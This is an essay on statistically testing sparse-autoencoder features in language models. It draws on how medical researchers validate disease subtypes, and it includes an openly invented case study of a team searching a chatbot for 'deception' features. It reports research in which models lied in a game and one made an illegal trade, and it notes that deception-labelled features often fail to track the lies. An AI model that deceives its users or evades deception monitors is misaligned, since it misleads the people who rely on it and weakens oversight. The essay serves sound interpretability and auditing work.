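The SAE gave little benefit on any type of model. The most useful tools didn't look inside the model, but internal tools helped with some of the easier cases. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, success averaged 46.9 per cent with the five internal tools and 40.2 per cent with chat alone.

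This is a demanding test of usefulness, but a failure can have several causes. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that surfaced relevant evidence often didn't help the agent, which might use them too little, fail to separate the evidence from the noise, or draw no conclusion from it. The 50 general questions may also not have triggered behaviours that appear only in specific situations. The SAE was a ready-made one from the company Goodfire, so it may have had no feature for a behaviour that the team added to the model later. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by running each altered model on text that triggers its behaviour and checking whether any feature tracks it, first with the ready-made SAE and then with one trained on the altered model.

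## How should a newly discovered set of features be tested?

Researchers can check a new set of features with the same kinds of tests that exposed the weaknesses of the disease subtypes. Some of these tests are easier to run on a language model than on patients, but others are harder to interpret.

### How models differ from patients

Researchers can run as many texts through a model as their computing budget allows, while a hospital can study only the patients who arrive. They can therefore avoid the overfitting in the depression study, which had barely more patients than variables. But with a million texts, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more than its p-value. Adding more text from one source also doesn't test whether the results would hold for text from another.

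A model produces the same activations every time it runs the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences, so running a text twice is not informative in the way that scanning a patient twice is. Data thinning in its usual form doesn't work either, because without measurement noise to divide, the two parts it produces are copies of each other.

Researchers can alter any internal part of a model, which doctors can seldom do to a patient. However, the result depends on both the altered part and how the rest of the network reacts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, yet permanent damage to the region causes only a temporary deficit, because the sudden change also upsets other circuits, which later recover. In language models,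 later layers partly compensate when a researcher removes a component, and how much they compensate varies with the input.

Researchers can also test their discovery method on a model they have built with known structure. For example, they could train a model to deceive in exactly two ways and check whether the method finds two. If it finds four, they know the method has failed before they apply it to a model whose structure is unknown. Medical researchers can't run this test for sepsis because they can't create patients with two known types of it.

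Other differences make features harder to test than disease subtypes. Because features overlap, researchers testing for separation have to specify whether they mean separation between features or between texts. There is also no natural population of texts, since researchers often write the prompts themselves, whereas no researcher chooses the proportions in which patients arrive at a hospital. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) uses separate lists of scenarios for fabrication (saying something false) and omission (leaving something out). That is sensible for comparing the two, but a team that clustered the responses might only recover its own lists. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes features that are active almost only when the model is told to be truthful, or almost only when it is told to deceive, but these features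 may respond to the wording of the instruction. The lesson from sepsis, that groups can depend on where the data came from, therefore applies even more strongly to models.

A sepsis subtype could guide treatment for decades, but a developer may replace a model within months. A procedure that others can rerun on the next model is therefore more useful than a list of features from the replaced model.

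Finally, interpretability research has no agreed outcome comparable to patient survival. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, lists the lack of accepted metrics for faithfulness, completeness and usefulness among the field's main problems. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. Researchers can use a model's behaviour as the outcome, but they have to define that behaviour first, which is hard even for lying. For example, the working definition of deception in *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) includes failing to acknowledge uncertainty, which other people might call overconfidence.

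### Is it enough for a description to be useful?

A description may be useful without being real, like the diagnosis of high blood pressure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly supports this view, since it treats explanations as simplified models that people build for a purpose. But it says that a claim of usefulness also needs a null model and an estimate of uncertainty.

The objection holds when researchers claim only that a feature is useful. The question-mark feature helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their training data regardless of its role in the model. Other uses require stronger claims about the features. For example, an auditor who monitors four groups of deception features and sees no activity may conclude that the model is not deceiving anyone. That conclusion is safe only if the four groups cover all the ways the model deceives.

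DeLeeuw and colleagues found preliminary evidence against relying on feature labels. They gave 38 models a game transcript in which lying about a secret role was the best way to win, and every model lied at least once. In Google's Gemma, most of the features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, the team adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, and the model kept lying. Some models had as few as two trials.

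The team had more success with insider trading. A plot of feature activity separated responses that made an illegal trade from refusals. However, the features that differed most had labels such as "trade execution code patterns", so the plot may show which responses discuss placing a trade. The team also made a heatmap of the features with the largest differences, which was bound to show a contrast because they were selected for that contrast.

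### The seven strategies applied to a model

All seven strategies that Agelink van Rentergem and colleagues found in autism research have counterparts for models, though some correspond only loosely.

| Strategy | Test on a model | Where the translation is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-method replication | Group the same features with a different kind of algorithm, or learn them with another kind of dictionary | Different types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) share most of their assumptions, so their agreement counts for less |
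| Subtype separation | Compare a validity index with its values on data without groups | One text can activate features from several groups |
| Independent replication | Train a new SAE on fresh text and repeat every step | Fresh text from the same source resembles new patients at the same hospital |
| Temporal stability | Repeat the analysis on later checkpoints (saved stages of training) or the next version of the model | Very loose: developers change a model on purpose, whereas patients change by themselves |
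| External validation | Compare the groups on behaviour that played no part in finding them | Researchers must first agree on which behaviour matters |
| Parallel validation | Repeat the analysis with paraphrased or translated prompts | Whether two prompts measure the same thing is a matter of judgement |
| Predictive validation | Predict what the model does later in a conversation or in a new situation | "Later" may mean seconds, not years |

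Agelink van Rentergem and colleagues consider independent replication the most valuable strategy because it can both confirm and refute. They add that it can refute a result only if it stays close to the original study. For features, this is a reason to do two replications, one with a new SAE on the same model and one on a different model. The first is better at refuting the groups because the model hasn't changed, but finding them again in a different model would be more impressive.

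### Registering predictions when experiments are cheap

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their predictions and planned analysis before they see the results. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends preregistration for AI research, where publication venues don't require it, but says it can make projects longer and more stressful.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that registration is more necessary when an experiment costs only a dollar and takes 30 seconds. That seems right, because a researcher can easily try 20 versions of an analysis. If there is no real effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 64 per cent. The paper adds that researchers can still explore as much as they like, provided they label the results as exploratory.

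Another problem is that when an experiment is easy to run, a researcher can run it privately and then "predict" its result. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) describes a partial safeguard. The code opened two of the studies' sealed test sets only if the registered plan was on file and unmodified, and a fixed script opened every test set only once. But a researcher could still generate similar data and look at that. It would be safer to have a second team write the test scenarios.

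A plan should also say what will happen if a measurement doesn't work. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) sorts its registered predictions into passed, failed and unscoreable. It also lists in advance the results that would refute its claims, and two of the seven that applied occurred. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) shows why "unscoreable" is a useful category. In one model, an edit to the activations made no measurable difference to the text in 1,126 of 1,164 cases. The paper doesn't treat this as proof that the edit had no effect, because a small internal change alters the text only when it changes which token the model ranks first.

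Researchers can still report analyses they thought of after writing their plan. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) lists its unplanned analyses so that readers can give them less weight.

### Correcting for thousands of features

Searching a large dictionary carries the same risk as the salmon scan. At a threshold of p < 0.001, about 66 of 65,536 features would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false positive. A less strict method is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features selected.

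*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* does this with "knockoffs", artificial features with the same correlations as the real ones but no additional information about the property of interest. It took the 512 most active of 32,768 features in Pythia-70M and made a knockoff of each. A regression then used all 1,024 to predict whether film reviews were positive. Each real feature received the score

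W = |its weight| − |its knockoff's weight|

If a feature carries no information of its own, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore shows how many strongly positive ones to expect by chance. The method selects every feature with W ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest value for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −τ) / (number with W ≥ τ) ≤ 0.1

This selected 129 features, of which about 13 at most should be false on average.

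Failing this test doesn't show that a feature is noise or spurious, although the paper concludes this about the other 75 per cent. The method tests whether a feature adds information beyond all the others, so it may reject two useful features that are near-duplicates. The paper also treats features with strongly negative scores as misleading, although some such scores are expected by chance. The guarantee is only approximate here, because the knockoffs come from a Gaussian distribution and SAE features are mostly zero.

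Interventions need the same correction. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the number of runs, n, needed to estimate a rate to within ±ε with confidence 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating one rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes 738 runs. A researcher who tests 2,000 features and applies the Bonferroni correction must divide the allowed 5 per cent chance of error by 2,000, which raises the number to 2,258 runs per feature, or 4.5 million in total. Testing four groups of features takes about 4,000 runs in total. Grouping features can make an experiment practical even if the groups have no natural boundaries.

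The formula assumes that the researcher fixes n in advance. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good makes false positives more likely. Asiaee uses confidence intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. One version also narrows when the results vary little. For a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2, this version needed 102 runs to establish that the circuit recovered at least 90 per cent of a behaviour, compared with 1,875 for a simpler version. Asiaee notes that an estimate can be precise even if the researcher measured the wrong thing.

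### An invented case: four kinds of deception

The following team, models and numbers are invented. The team studies Model A, a chatbot, using an SAE with 65,536 features. They collect 3,000 deceptive and 3,000 honest responses and keep the 2,000 features whose activity differs most between the two sets. They cluster these features' directions with k-means, trying two to ten groups. The silhouette score is highest for four groups, at 0.12. After reading the passages that activate each group most strongly, the team names the groups fabrication, omission, flattery and feigned inability. They announce that Model A has four distinct mechanisms of deception.

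That announcement claims that the groups are separate, that they would recur, and that Model A uses each one to deceive in a different way. The team also needs a definition of deception that doesn't mention features. They count a response as deceptive if people who see only the conversation judge that it would give the user a false belief about facts in the prompt. Requested fiction and sarcasm don't count. The *Case Study* of SAE features points out that researchers rarely check whether a "deception" feature is also active on such text, so the team includes both as comparison cases.

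A second team that has not seen the groups writes the test scenarios. They pair each kind of deception with every topic, so that a group can't pass by detecting a topic such as finance or games. The first team then registers these predictions.

| Test | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Null model | The silhouette is higher than in at least 95% of data sets without groups |
| Full rerun | The adjusted Rand index (ARI) between runs is at least 0.6 |
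| Second model | Each group has a counterpart that shares at least 70% of its responses |
| Continuous scores | Group labels improve predictions based on the scores |
| Intervention | Removing a group reduces its own kind of deception by at least 10 percentage points more than removing random features does |

For the null model, the team draws 999 artificial sets of 2,000 directions from a single Gaussian with the same mean and correlations as the real directions. They cluster each set in the same way and record its best silhouette. It is 0.12 or higher in 309 sets, so p = (1 + 309) / 1,000 = 0.31. The data give no reason to believe the groups are separate, so the team drops the word "distinct" and describes them as four regions that it has marked out.

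They also shuffle the "deceptive" and "honest" labels and select features again. In the real data, all 2,000 selected features differ by at least 0.1 standard deviations between the two kinds of response. The shuffled data contain about seven features that differ this much, on average, so nearly all of the 2,000 are related to deception or to something that accompanies it.

Repeating only the k-means step gives an ARI of 0.95. The team then reruns the full process by training five new SAEs on fresh text, collecting new responses, selecting features again and clustering them. Because the dictionaries differ, the team compares how the groupings sort 1,000 of the sealed deceptive responses, assigning each response to the group whose features are most active. A typical rerun looks like this.

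| Original group | Fabrication (rerun) | Omission (rerun) | Flattery (rerun) | Feigned inability (rerun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 210 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Omission | 20 | 200 | 15 | 15 |
| Flattery | 10 | 15 | 115 | 110 |
| Feigned inability | 10 | 15 | 110 | 115 |

The ARI is 0.39, so the prediction fails. The table shows that the reruns don't separate flattery from feigned inability. Merging the two would raise the ARI to 0.64, but the team thought of this after seeing the result. So they register the three-group version and test it on another 1,000 sealed responses, where the ARI is 0.62. The team now claims three regions, one of which mixes flattery with feigned inability.

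The team repeats the whole procedure on Model B, from another developer, using the same conversations so that the groupings can be compared. The fabrication and omission groups have counterparts in Model B that share 76 and 72 per cent of their responses, but the mixed group has none. The mixed group may still be real in Model A, but the team can no longer present it as something that models have in common. Because both models were reading lies rather than telling them, this result concerns only how they represent deceptive text.

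For the comparison with continuous scores, the team averages the activity of the fabrication features and of the omission features separately in each response. They use these two scores to predict whether Model A will repeat a lie when the user challenges it.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Group label | 0.63 |
| Two continuous scores | 0.71 |
| Scores and label | 0.71 |
| Linear probe on all activations | 0.78 |

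The labels add no predictive power to the scores, so the team stops describing "kinds" of deception and reports two scales. The probe predicts better than the scales, so the scales are not the best tool for detection. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports a similar real result, in which SAE features from Gemma 2 27B were generally no better than the raw activations at detecting several types of lie.

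Finally, the team removes each set of features while Model A writes its responses. For comparison, they remove 100 random sets with the same number of features and similar activity.

| Features removed | Fabricates when tempted | Omits when tempted | Writes fiction when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| Fabrication | 38% | 47% | 78% |
| Omission | 57% | 46% | 89% |
| Random sets, median and 95% range | 58% (53–62) | 49% (44–53) | 88% (85–91) |

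Removing the omission features has no more effect than removing random ones. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but the team has no evidence that Model A uses these features to omit things. The fabrication features pass the registered test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a necessity score, the share of a behaviour that disappears, which here is 1 − 38/60, or 0.37. It also defines specificity:

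specificity = (change in the target behaviour) / (sum of the changes in all the behaviours tested)

This is 22 / (22 + 3), or 0.88, if only the two kinds of deception are counted. Including fiction lowers it to 22 / (22 + 3 + 12), or 0.59. A researcher who left out fiction would have reported a highly specific deception mechanism. But the features seem to help Model A invent things, whether or not anyone is deceived. The team concludes that Model A has a set of features that contributes to invented content, and that removing it prevents about a third of the model's fabricated lies.

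Real experiments also need random sets of features for comparison. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) counted a feature as related to deception if steering it changed whether the model revealed a secret key, and found 112 such features. But a strong edit to an unrelated feature might also change the answer, so the count means little without knowing how often that happens.

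### How existing frameworks compare

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about circuits, has five headings. Construct validity means that researchers have defined the thing they claim to have found, and measurement validity means that their instruments are reliable. Internal validity concerns cause and effect within the model, and external validity concerns whether the result generalises. Interpretive validity means that the wording of the claim fits the evidence. A claim is only as strong as the evidence under its weakest heading. The framework gives no overall score because, as its *Design Principles* explains, two circuits with the same score could have quite different gaps in their evidence.

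The framework places SAE features as a class in its lowest tiers, between "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive". But its standard can be met, at least for toy models. Its case study of a small network that does modular addition reaches "Validated (within scope)" because researchers have worked out the network's entire algorithm.

Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* traces construct validity to 1955 work by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, so the framework shares some of its origins with psychiatry. But none of its criteria tests whether groups are separate or form a continuum. The invented team would have needed a null model without groups to discover that problem.

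*Understanding AI from the Inside* also proposes five dimensions. One of them, whether an explanation helps people, is missing from the invented case. To test it, researchers would show the explanation to some participants and not to others, then compare how well the two groups predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. According to the survey, such studies are slow and expensive, and its pass marks may be arbitrary.

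Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* sets a stricter standard for prediction. The researcher must register a prediction before generating the test data, intervene with controls, and then test the claim under new conditions without adjusting any settings. In a trial on small recurrent networks, 13 of 15 hypotheses failed their registered thresholds, so the procedure can reject claims. One surviving claim correctly identified most cases in 300 newly trained networks, but training 300 large language models for such a test would be too expensive.

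Some proposals concern what researchers should disclose. *Position* (2026) argues that papers making causal claims should state the assumptions that connect the experiment to the claim, such as the assumption that an edit doesn't work through a normally dormant pathway. The paper's audits found no sections devoted to such assumptions. But the main audit covered only ten papers, and a follow-up on 30 relied on abstracts and metadata, which are a poor guide to what a full paper discusses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that if several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them.

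Other proposals are more abstract. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, by Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, offers axioms that define what counts as a mechanistic interpretation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. No family meets all three standards, and SAEs fail on reproducibility.

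### Cost, order and exploratory work

The cheapest tests usually also come first logically. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* puts definition before measurement, measurement before cause and effect, and all of these before generalisation. In its example, researchers present a score of 0.48 as causal evidence, although random directions score 0.44. Testing such a result on five more models would waste money.

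A null model often takes little compute. Shuffling labels reuses stored activations, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 random draws are enough to reach p < 0.05, since the smallest possible p-value is 1/21. That is enough for a single test, but with a Bonferroni correction, four tests need at least 79 draws and 2,000 tests need 39,999. Training six new SAEs would probably take the invented team more compute than anything else, so it makes sense to run the null models first.

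The order of the tests can depend on the claim. Mechanistic Validity requires proof of reliability before any causal test, but a feature that appears in only one dictionary could still affect the model. A team that claims only that the feature has an effect can start with an intervention and random controls, which takes much less compute than training new SAEs. Training new SAEs is still necessary if the team claims to have found the model's four kinds of deception.

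When researchers only want hypotheses, they can skip preregistration, the second model and the intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework. Even so, a quick null model that repeats the feature selection could save months of work on a chance pattern. Researchers should record how many analyses they tried and set aside some text for a later test. They could also number their groups instead of naming them, since readers may take a name like "feigned inability" as a finding.

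The exemption ends when other people start to rely on the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. If a developer wants to use the four groups to decide whether a model is safe to release, the team has to run the tests it skipped, on text it has not used.
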